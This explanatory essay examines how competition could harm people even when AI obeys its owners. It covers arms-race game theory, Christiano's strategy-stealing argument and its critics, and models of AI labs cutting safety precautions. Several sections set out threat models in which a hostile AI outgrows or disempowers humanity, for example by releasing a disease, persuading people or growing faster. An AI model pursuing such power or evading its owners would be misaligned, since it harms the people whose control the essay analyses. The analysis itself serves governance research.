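# Bad equilibria with aligned AI: how military, economic and physical competition could trap humanity

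## What it means for a world with aligned AI to go badly

A bad equilibrium with aligned AI is a state in which every AI system does what its owner wants, but people still end up badly off because competition between owners rewards choices that harm people. The problem arises among the people, companies and states that own the systems, or between those owners and everyone else. This worry predates today's AI systems and is separate from the better-known fear that AI will escape human control.

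Here, aligned AI means AI that does what its owner or operator intends. Allan Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, describes the alignment problem as building AI agents that take as their goals the intentions of their human principal, meaning whoever they act for. Many people use the term more broadly, for AI that shares human values at large, as Dafoe (2020) did in an earlier essay also titled *AI Governance*. The broader definition would exclude much of the problem discussed here. Under the narrow definition, two opposing armies whose drones follow every order both have aligned AI. So does a firm whose purchasing system finds the cheapest supplier, regardless of conditions in the supplier's factory.

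Aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would not by itself rule out a bad outcome, though this doesn't make any particular one likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several remaining dangers, including takeover by whichever humans control the superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, and races for resources beyond Earth. The paper disputes an all-or-nothing view held by many people who expect superintelligence, in which either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and people use the aligned AI to solve everything else. It argues that some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only beforehand.

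It is also hard to say who is to blame in such cases. Dafoe's 2020 essay distinguishes what he calls structural risks from misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where developers fail to prevent a harm they could have foreseen. His example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. No one can identify a single person who would have prevented these effects by having better motives or taking more care.

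### Why both sides build

The trap is an equilibrium in the sense used in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. In an equilibrium, no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone, even if all would prefer another situation. For example, two states, A and B, can each either show restraint or build up weapons. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

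| | B restrains | B builds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds up** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to show restraint, A gets 4 from building and 3 from restraint, so it builds. If A expects B to build, A gets 2 from building and 1 from restraint, so it still builds. B faces the same payoffs and also builds. Each state ends up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a perfectly aligned AI adviser does not help the states escape it. If A's government asked what would serve A best, its adviser would correctly answer "build", and B's adviser would give B the same answer.

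Real rivals face this choice more than once, which can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose the two states choose every year, and each values next year's payoff at *d* times this year's, where *d* is between 0 and 1. If both show restraint for ever, each gets a total worth 3/(1 − *d*). If one cheats and its rival responds by building for ever after, the cheat gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, a total worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good whenever *d* is 1/2 or more. So two moderately patient states can hold each other to the better outcome, provided that each can see the other cheating and that one year's lead does not become permanent, because a state that could keep getting 4 every year would gain by cheating however patient it was.

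AI could weaken both conditions. In a 2022 chapter, Dafoe notes that outsiders can verify nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than the deployment of dangerous cyber-weapons. He also observes that once a state could reliably retaliate, developing its nuclear forces further had little strategic value, since a 300th warhead adds little, whereas each advance in AI may continue to give an advantage. However, AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a 2024 wiki page, suggests that AI might provide better information about who is ahead in an arms race, and that this could reduce racing because rivals think a race is worth running only if the winner is uncertain.

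Dafoe estimates how much danger sensible leaders would accept, using a standard model in which two rivals keep raising the level of risk until one gives up. On average, each accepts a loss equal to a third of the prize's value. Suppose a leader thinks winning would improve on the status quo by as much as nuclear war would worsen it. That leader would rationally accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Few prizes are worth that much, but a leader who believes this one is would still take the risk. The model assumes that both sides are rational and see each other's risk-taking clearly, and Dafoe thinks a real race could go much worse.

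### What sets the payoffs

The numbers in the table were invented. In the world, military, economic and physical conditions determine them.

States face military pressure because no authority above them makes and enforces law, a condition international relations scholars call anarchy. Each state arms for its own safety, which makes the others feel less safe. In 2022, Dafoe put the world's military spending at $2 trillion a year and the number of nuclear warheads on high alert at 2,000.

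Economic pressure works on firms in a similar way. A company that voluntarily switches to a safer but more expensive pesticide may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and then nobody is better off. AI Impacts adds a less obvious case. Shoppers today don't have the attention to compare every price, so employers have some room to treat workers better than they have to. An AI tool that compared everything would remove that room, and many workers would be worse off in exchange for small savings to customers.

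"Physical" here means what weapons, energy, matter and distance allow. For example, seawater hides submarines from radar, a factory cannot use more energy than its owner can obtain, and no ship can travel faster than light. These facts limit what any competitor can do, however capable its AI is.

They also do much to determine the offence-defence balance, which is the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to defend. Dafoe's 2020 essay, drawing on earlier work in international relations, explains that a shift in the balance can make war more tempting or make states more afraid of attack. In the table, such a shift can change which choice is better. Suppose someone invents a cheap and reliable defence, so that a state building alone gets only 2.8 instead of 4, while the state that restrained gets 2.5 instead of 1. Restraint is now better whether the other side restrains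 (3 against 2.8) or builds (2.5 against 2), even though the governments are no kinder than before. An invention that favoured attackers would shift the payoffs the other way, and even peaceful governments would build.

Lock-in means that a state of affairs becomes very hard to change and could last indefinitely. An equilibrium is not necessarily locked in, since governments fall, new technologies change the payoffs, and arms races have ended. A bad equilibrium becomes far more serious if AI prevents such changes, for instance by letting a regime watch everyone and enforce its orders without needing anyone's loyalty. Dafoe calls this possibility robust totalitarianism. He also describes how lock-in could happen without a tyrant, if competition spreads certain kinds of country, company or autonomous AI until no one with other values has any power. People could also lock in a good arrangement,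 and some proposed escapes from bad equilibria depend on doing so.

### What an agreement can and cannot fix

In the arms race above, both states would gladly sign a treaty if they could trust it. Competition can also lead to bad outcomes that some competitors would not sign a treaty to prevent, even if they could trust it. Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew this distinction in a July 2025 talk called "Can Goodness Compete?". Schaeffer (2025) took notes on the talk in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*.

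Negative-sum competition leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. Carlsmith's examples include arms races and a race to colonise the universe in which everyone wastes resources to move faster. The parties can avoid this waste through coordination if they foresee it and make credible commitments to prevent it. Because nobody wants the waste, Carlsmith considers this the easier problem and is optimistic that coordination will avoid many such cases. However, Schaeffer's notes from the workshop describe the likelihood of successful coordination as "not at all clear".

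Carlsmith's harder problem is competition in which good values are at an inherent disadvantage. The rival might be willing to lie and exploit, might have no frail human bodies to protect, or might save the resources that the other side uses to make sure its successors still share its values. In such cases the people with good values cannot simply copy whatever works for their rivals, as the "strategy-stealing assumption" implies they can, and the rival may have no reason to make a deal. For example, if A likes having weapons for their own sake, and its payoff in the earlier table rises by 3 points whenever it builds, then the arms race is worth 5 to A and mutual restraint still only 3, so A will reject even the fairest treaty B can offer. Carlsmith's most extreme example is a "locust-like" value system, which prizes growth and consumption as such. The usual answer is to prevent that kind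 of competitor from arising or growing strong, but he finds the degree of control this would take frightening in its own right.

The same distinction helps clarify the term "alignment tax", the competitive disadvantage of having AI that does the right thing. Part of that disadvantage is technical, since a system that reliably pursues its owner's goals may take longer or cost more to build. Another part comes from the goals themselves, since an AI that faithfully refuses to deceive people for an honest owner gives up whatever deception would have won. Better engineering could eliminate the technical part, but the honest owner would still have the disadvantage that comes from refusing to deceive.

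Humans would not necessarily lose if machines outworked them. Carlsmith expects biological humans to be uncompetitive in almost every kind of labour at the limit of what technology allows, but he distinguishes labour from the values that direct it, and both from the things those values are about. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their sleeping children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what those values are about. The parent does not need to be good at fighting. Similarly, AI systems could do all the earning and defending for people who do neither, and human values would remain competitive even though human labour had not.

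Carlsmith calls this picture weird and sees many problems with it. It depends heavily on people continuing to own and direct the AI after they have stopped being useful, and some authors expect them to lose that position bit by bit, a process known as gradual disempowerment. The distinction between losing jobs and losing control is still useful, because mass unemployment would not by itself be the kind of failure at issue here. The outcome depends on who directs the machines and on whether caring about people puts an owner at a disadvantage.

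### Where the idea comes from

In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson published an economic model that seemed to confirm that machine intelligence has "Malthusian implications for population and wages". In a Malthusian economy, population grows until wages fall to subsistence, and machine workers can multiply far faster than people. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* imagines such a world, in which evolved machine agents have displaced biological humans economically without any single moment of takeover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) had already considered how evolutionary competition might entrench impoverished values and forms of life.

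Dafoe grouped these ideas under the name "value erosion". He generalised the familiar point that AI developers cut corners on safety under the pressure of a race. In any high-stakes contest, he argued, competitors feel pressure to give up things of value that trade off against performance. His possible present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. He also cites Mark Zuckerberg's prepared talking points for Congress, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that groups declining an advantageous technology eventually either adopt it or lose their resources to a group that has it.

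That generalisation holds only where there is a real trade-off. Car makers advertise safety because buyers pay for it, so competition makes cars safer. Dafoe considers a broader objection, that centuries of technological and military rivalry have coincided with people becoming richer and freer. He replies that life did not obviously improve after the adoption of farming, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labour more valuable and states needed educated, willing citizens. AI could end both conditions. That seems a fair reason not to extrapolate from the last two hundred years, but it doesn't show that the trend will reverse. AI Impacts also notes that it knows of no case in which this kind of dynamic caused existential-scale harm.

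Researchers began meeting regularly on the subject in 2025. That July, David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised a workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" alongside a machine-learning conference. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Besides Carlsmith's talk, the workshop included a paper by Morgan MacInnes and Dafoe, which argued that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. Competition therefore selects among institutions, and a harmless-looking technology can lower welfare if it gives an edge to institutions that limit welfare. Schaeffer, who was in the audience, couldn't tell whether this was a platitude or plainly wrong. The premises are hard to dispute, but they leave open whether selection raises or lowers welfare, which depends on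 which institutions a given technology favours. Liam Patell of the research group GovAI replied to the paper with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which an equilibrium that preserves welfare can exist when only two states compete. How reassuring that is depends on how many states count as competitors.

In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud says that no one has yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. He also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, which is a reason to read his conclusion as a description of a very young field and at most weak evidence that no such trajectory exists.

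The organisers of a second workshop, held in San Diego in December 2025, asked participants to assume that people can control or align advanced AI and to consider what comes next. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included a talk by Beren Millidge on when competition leads to recognisable values. One of the organisers came away from the day thinking that many human values are "pretty convergent", since many animals share them. If so, competition might spare more of them than Hanson's or Bostrom's scenarios suggest. The same organiser thought that nobody yet had good answers about how the world could be nice for humans after AGI, although participants were starting to converge on useful approaches. For a third meeting, planned for Berkeley in May 2026, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* listed as an open question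 whether any equilibria preserve "non-competitive human values".

Duvenaud did not think humanity was obviously doomed. The best plan he could see after the first workshop was basically to ask the AI what to do and hope that property rights hold.

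## The argument that aligned AI would protect its owners' share of power

Some researchers have a more definite reason for optimism than Duvenaud's. If people have AI as good as anyone else's, they can do whatever their rivals do, so they shouldn't lose ground. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in a 2019 essay. He was mainly thinking of a contest between people and an AI system with its own goals, but the same reasoning applies when the rival is a company or government whose AI obeys it perfectly.

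Suppose that people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls the other 1%. The hostile AI has some plan for turning its 1% into as much power as possible. People could divide their resources equally among 99 groups and have each group follow the same plan. The hostile AI and the 99 groups would then each start with 1% and do the same thing, so none should expect to do better than the rest. The hostile AI would end up with about 1% of the influence over the future, and people would keep 99%. People might do even better by joining forces to shut the hostile AI down.

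The hostile AI has definite goals, but people have not yet worked out what they want in the long run, so they need what Christiano calls flexible influence, meaning resources and power that are useful for many different goals. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the hostile AI could use, a similarly sized group of people has a counterpart that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. In the public version of his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian competing against an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only at the end, when the AI makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes something happier.

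The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of board games. In some games, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no guaranteed winning strategy, because if such a strategy existed, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use it. Christiano likewise expected an aligned AI to search for good plans by the same methods as its rival, not to watch and imitate it, so the argument would not fail just because the rival kept its plans secret.

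### The theorem behind the argument

Christiano's argument rests on a result that Jessica Taylor proved in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a share. The shares add up to 1, and none can be negative. Each player's share depends on everyone's actions and on a fact about the world, *X*, which the players may not know. The game is symmetric if any two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

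Taylor's theorem concerns a coalition that contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1. If the coalition knows how the other players choose their actions, it has a strategy that gives it an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever *X* is. In Christiano's case, *k* is 100.

To prove this, suppose 99 players face one rival, who builds mines with a probability of 70% and solar farms with a probability of 30%. Each of the 99 chooses independently with the same probabilities. All 100 players are now in identical positions, so they have equal expected shares, and since the shares add up to 1, each expects 1/100. If the rival is a team, the majority divides into teams of the same size, and each one copies the rival team as a whole. The majority therefore never has to coordinate on a larger scale than the rival does, which helps because a small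 group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

The guarantee is weaker when a coalition can't be divided evenly into teams the size of its opposition. A coalition of 66 players facing 34 can form only one team of 34, with 32 players left over, so the theorem guarantees it only half. A commenter pointed out that no better general guarantee is possible, because in some games a coalition of just under two-thirds cannot get more than half.

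Taylor proves that minorities get almost no protection, using a game in which everyone picks a number and the players who picked the most popular one share the prize. Suppose there are 100 players and 1,000 numbers. A coalition of 51 can secretly agree on a random number. Each of the other 49 players has a one in 1,000 chance of matching it, and together they can expect less than a thousandth of the prize. No country or company today holds a majority of the world's resources, so the theorem does not guarantee any of them security against an alliance of all the others, and it applies to people as a group only if they act as one bloc.

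Taylor also points out that real competitors are in different positions. For example, a plan for mining copper is useless to someone who has no copper. She suggests treating an "action" as a general method for turning one's circumstances into a plan, but admits it isn't obvious how to work out a rival's method well enough to copy it.

### Christiano's eleven exceptions

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Solving the alignment problem removes only one of them, the risk that people can't build AI that pursues their goals as effectively as a hostile AI pursues its own. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on the essay, sorts most of the list into three kinds: some goals are easier to pursue than others, people want things besides influence, and competition can change how much there is to divide.

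Goals that are easy to check are easier to pursue, for institutions as well as for AI. A company can reward its managers for profit more easily than for wisdom, and if it rewards the wrong thing, aligned AI will help the managers achieve it. Simple goals also make it easier to coordinate. A thousand people can probably agree on a plan to make money faster than on a plan to achieve justice.

Christiano also lists value drift, the change in values from one generation to the next. An AI system might keep the same goal forever, while the descendants of today's owners might use their inheritance for purposes the owners would have hated. Preventing drift also takes resources, which gives an advantage to the rivals Carlsmith describes who don't care what their successors value. Drift is not always a loss, though, since few people today regret having different values from their medieval ancestors.

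Human bodies are a more obvious weakness. People have to stay alive to enjoy their resources or decide what to do with them. An AI that can survive without people could release a disease, and they would be unable to respond in kind. This matters less if the rival is a human group, whose members can also fall ill, but such a group might immunise itself first or not mind dying. Aligned AI could protect its owners, but their lives might be severely restricted. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who finds the strategy-stealing idea useful, notes that keeping up with a rival might in principle mean staying in a bunker, safe from germs and largely cut off from outside ideas.

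The argument isolates owners from ideas because persuasion is also dangerous. Christiano counts it as two separate problems. People who stay in touch with the world risk having a skilled persuader corrupt their judgement, and wherever public opinion matters, values that are easy to argue for have an advantage over values that are hard to explain. An AI could filter everything its owner reads, but then the owner would have trouble finding out if the filter was wrong.

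The remaining items on the list are threats, recklessness, the many other things people want, and a speculative worry about simulated worlds that has little to do with competition between owners.

The moral constraints Carlsmith lists may not always be a disadvantage, because partners may prefer to deal with someone they can trust. But the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and then a good owner could copy it only by causing the harm they wanted to prevent. The success of liberal societies over the past century is some evidence that decent arrangements compete well, but Carlsmith thinks a hundred years is too small a sample of possible political systems.

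He also worries about less reflective rivals. Someone who never asks whether a profitable method causes suffering can move faster than someone who stops to check, even if both would condemn the method on reflection. Locust-like values are an extreme case, because anyone who matched such a rival's rate of consumption might destroy the resources they hoped to use.

### When one side fears disaster more

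Taylor's theorem also requires a fixed total, but wars and accidents can destroy much of what the parties are competing for. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing critic of the strategy-stealing assumption, gives a small example in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Two players, A and B, compete for something that at most one of them can win, with the following payoffs:

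| | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's payoff** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **B's payoff** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In a game between two players, A would prefer to win but would accept B winning. B doesn't care what happens if it loses. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same options, and pressing the button gives B a 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

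We can solve the game by starting with B's decision. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing, so B would press. A can foresee this. Passing would therefore give A a 60% chance that B wins, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

Nobody presses the button, and neither player could have done better without the other doing worse. B still gets everything, even though A had the same button and moved first. A could have copied B's strategy, but A cared about avoiding ruin, so the risk wasn't worth it. Dai likewise concludes that the more altruistic side can't credibly threaten to destroy everything, so it can't copy a rival who can.

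In reply, Greenblatt argued that once people have solved alignment, the contest is close to unit-sum for anyone who mainly cares about the very long run, because they care about their share of long-run resources. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a physical catastrophe that destroys the universe's resources. Dai replied that large wars could also destroy a significant part of those resources, and that even the possibility of war changes how the sides bargain. Dai seems right about the structure of the game, but how much it matters depends on how likely such a war is and how differently the two sides feel about it, and he assumes answers to both in his example.

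Small groups have a milder version of the same advantage. If everyone benefits from preventing a catastrophe, a group with 99% of the world's resources has good reason to pay for prevention even if nobody else does, so a group with 1% can contribute nothing, enjoy the same safety and invest the money it saves.

Christiano was less worried about recklessness, at least about accidents, because he thought extinction would be much easier to cause deliberately than through carelessness. Dai pointed out that some people might try to cause it, for instance because they believed it would end suffering. Christiano agreed that people who want an empty universe have an advantage.

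### How a small rival could catch up

Faster growth can erase a very large lead. Suppose people start with 99 units of resources, which double every two years, and a rival starts with 1 unit, which doubles every year. After *t* years, people have 99 × 2^(*t*/2) units and the rival has 2^*t*. They are level when 2^(*t*/2) = 99, after about 13 years.

| Year | People's units | Rival's units | Rival's share |
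|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 560 | 32 | 5% |
| 10 | 3,168 | 1,024 | 24% |
| 13.3 | 9,801 | 9,801 | 50% |
| 20 | 101,376 | 1,048,576 | 91% |

By year 20, people are about a thousand times richer than at the start but have lost control of most of the world's resources. The rival would have been easy to overlook for the first five years.

If everyone has equally good AI, the same investment should grow equally fast for everyone, so the gap has to come from something else, such as spending. Suppose that resources double every year when their owner reinvests all the returns. People who continually spend half their returns on houses, holidays and hospitals will double their resources only every two years, as in the table. If they spent a tenth of their returns, the rival would need about 66 years to catch up. If the only difference were that people spent 5% of their resources every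 year on preventing disasters, the rival would catch up in about 90 years. Laws that only one side obeys, a secret invention, better access to energy or a failure to act could also open a gap. Dai mentions his own failure to copy the strategy of investing in AI companies.

Christiano's answer to the spending problem is to count only the resources that people devote to the long run. Suppose they set aside 10 of their 99 units and reinvest everything those units earn. The 10 units will grow as fast as the rival's 1, so people will keep about 91% of the combined total. They lose some influence once, by choosing to spend the other 89 units on themselves, but their share doesn't keep shrinking. Dai found this too glib, since people might later wish they had set aside much more.

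The rival's growth also has limits. If everyone ran out of land and energy in year 5, its share would stop at about 5%. People with 99% of the world's resources could tax the rival, buy it out or forbid what it is doing, but they would have to notice the problem and agree on a response while they were still much stronger.

### Can an obedient AI keep up?

Dai had raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. Christiano's work on alignment aimed at AI that stays under its user's control and accepts correction. Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a goal directly, especially when hostile AI systems can exploit those mistakes. A user may also be unable to understand a rival's subtler strategies, let alone order their own AI to use them.

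Christiano replied that the user's instructions would be broad, something like an order to make money and ensure that the user stayed in control of it. He wasn't imagining someone telling an AI to start a car company because they had heard that car companies were profitable. The AI would judge which resources were worth having, using everything a hostile AI would know about the subject.

Dai thought Christiano was relying on two different ideas of what users want. Christiano had argued that such AI would be safe by describing it as serving narrow wishes, like arranging an appointment for Tuesday, but his argument that it could compete had it serving a wish as broad as acquiring influence. Christiano answered that the narrow designs were steps in training, and that the AI people eventually used would be much more capable.

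Dai also asked what would happen if a user failed to realise that some resource was valuable. Christiano answered that if users expect their rivals' resources to prove more useful, an AI that serves those users well will do what the rivals are doing. Dai replied that if he played chess against a superhuman AI, he might know that his opponent was getting into better positions, but his only option would be to hand every decision to an AI of his own that simply tried to win. Christiano had said he wouldn't have much time to continue, and they did not settle the matter.

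The chess example suggests that both were partly right. A player who hands the game to a machine as strong as the opponent will not lose through lack of skill, which supports Christiano. But the player can no longer check the moves. An owner who wants to keep up may therefore have to trust AI with decisions that no human can evaluate, and an AI aligned only well enough to follow clear orders may not deserve that trust. Christiano also worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

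Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, accepted that people with half of the world's resources would keep half of the future if the assumption were true, but he didn't think it was. He argued that a hostile AI could cause wars, pandemics and food shortages that hurt people far more than they hurt the AI, while people would argue among themselves and hold back because of laws, customs and taboos. He thought most of his reasons were consistent with Christiano's own list, but he would have called the assumption "more-or-less totally false", whereas Christiano had concluded that it was mostly right.

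Some of Byrnes's reasons are weaker when every AI has a human owner, because the rival's owner also needs food and may also have quarrelsome allies. Others still apply, particularly the advantage of a rival who ignores laws and taboos. Neither man measured how large each disadvantage would be, so the list alone can't show whether the assumption is mostly true or mostly false. The growth example suggests that a small disadvantage may not matter over ten years but can be decisive over a hundred.

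### What keeping a share is worth

If all the premises hold, a bloc with 99% of the world's resources can expect to keep, on average, at least 99% of the influence. A 99% chance of controlling everything and a 1% chance of losing everything also gives an expected share of 99%, but most people would not consider that safe. The figure also covers the bloc as a whole, so it would be the same if one family owned nearly everything in it.

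A constant share of power also doesn't mean that people are well off. In the arms race described earlier, if A and B copy each other perfectly, neither gains on the other, but each ends up with 2 when it could have had 3. Strategy stealing might stop a ruthless rival from overtaking everyone else, but it doesn't stop two rivals from making themselves equally worse off by matching whatever the other builds.

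## AI developers in 2026 and the cost of slowing down alone

The companies that build the most capable AI are rivals of this kind. Each can copy most of what the others do, and many of their leaders think the whole industry is moving too fast. In its charter, OpenAI says it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats such a race as a real prospect. Some of these companies slowed down for a while in 2026, so we can compare their behaviour with the predictions of economists' models.

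### A race that rewards cutting corners

Much of the later work builds on or disputes the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

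A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know everything about each other. The leader has a capability of 0.8, the follower has 0.7, and their enmity is 0.5. If both take full precautions, the leader wins safely and gets a payoff of 1, while the follower gets 0.5. But the follower could win by reducing its safety to just under 0.9, which would give it a payoff of almost 0.9. The leader would then reduce its own precautions to retake the lead, the follower would reduce its precautions again, and so on.

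The cutting stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.2. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.1, so winning would be worth less than 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the follower gains nothing by cutting further. The leader wins, as it would have if both had been careful, but there is now an 80% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.2 and the follower's from 0.5 to 0.1.

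In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were 0.2 ahead instead of 0.1, its safety would be 0.4. If the enmity were only 0.1, the leader could take full precautions with a lead of 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster if dropping all precautions is just enough to make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

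| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually does too, because a team's recklessness causes a disaster only if that team wins. With five equal teams, each has a one in five chance of winning, so cutting corners usually has no bad consequences for the team that does it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

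The surprising result is that it is safest for teams not to know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind it, has more reason to gamble.

### Precautions that aligned AI would still need

The same mathematics applies if the disaster comes from AI that obeys. A "precaution" can be anything that slows a team down, provided that skipping it could ruin the prize. Even if every company's AI were perfectly aligned, one company might spend three months making sure that customers can't use its model to design a pathogen, or protecting the model from thieves. A rival that skipped this work would reach the market first. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) suggests that the catastrophe in such models could also be AI replacing most jobs too quickly for society to cope.

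Checking AI's work is another example. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI tasks keep getting cheaper as computing power grows, but a person still needs time to check the results. Firms therefore gain by using unchecked work, while other people bear much of the risk. Part of their concern is misaligned AI, but checks also catch bad instructions from the AI's owners.

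The model assumes that a disaster destroys the winner's prize, which gives every team some reason to be careful. This assumption may not hold for aligned AI. If the harm falls on people outside the race, such as workers who lose their jobs, the winner keeps the whole prize. A team that cared only about its own payoff would then take no precautions that slowed it down.

### Why later models disagree

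Polborn assumes that every player ends up with a working product. Each chooses how much freedom to give its technology, and more freedom makes the product stronger. If the most permissive player exceeds a safe limit that nobody knows, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and those with stronger products are more likely to win.

A player who is stricter than the most permissive rival gives up strength without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions until the two match, and everyone ends up at the same level. The player who most wants to win determines how safe that level can be. In Polborn's numerical example, five players compete in a contest that strongly favours the strongest product. If all five think a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as winning would be good, the safest equilibrium has about a 5% chance of catastrophe. If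 one of them thinks it would be only ten times as bad, the chance rises to 32% for everyone.

More players make this race safer. If the most reckless player thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, the safest equilibrium has a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. With more players, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for whoever causes it. More dangerous equilibria also exist, because no player gains by being careful alone if all the others are as reckless as possible.

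*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. Polborn co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions. In the newer model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and being first is very valuable. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

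The effect of extra competitors therefore depends on when a firm's recklessness can hurt it. In the 2013 model, recklessness hurts a firm only if the firm wins, which is less likely in a larger field, but in Polborn's earlier model it can destroy the firm even if someone else has the better product. The AI industry has features of both models, because several companies sell similar products at once, but whichever company first automates AI research might leave the others behind. It is therefore hard to tell from the models whether merging AI companies would reduce the danger.

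The players in another model are the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first all increase the instability. Conditions for cooperation appear once Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. The companies in the other models can't attack one another, which partly explains why their races look less hostile. (Sabotage can also be a policy of deterrence, which belongs with nuclear weapons.)

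*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the idea that a danger shared by both sides would encourage restraint. If both sides would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it, it cancels out when each side compares acting first with waiting, leaving only the fear of coming second.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find more room for restraint because their two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so a firm that breaks away from a tie raises its own risk, and a pause by both lowers the risk. Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, but by only 5% if both kept to the pace of safety research. Both would prefer joint restraint only if racing carried more than a 5% annual risk of a disaster that ended their profits. Even then,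 each might still race if it expected the other to. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game with the same pattern. Two teams each choose once between always being safe and always being unsafe, and an unsafe team risks losing everything. If that risk is below about 52%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, both being safe is also an equilibrium, and above 92% it is the only one. The payoffs imply that both teams would do better if both were safe than if both were unsafe once the risk exceeded about 13%. Between 13% and 52%, both would therefore agree to be safe if the agreement could be enforced, but would break it otherwise.

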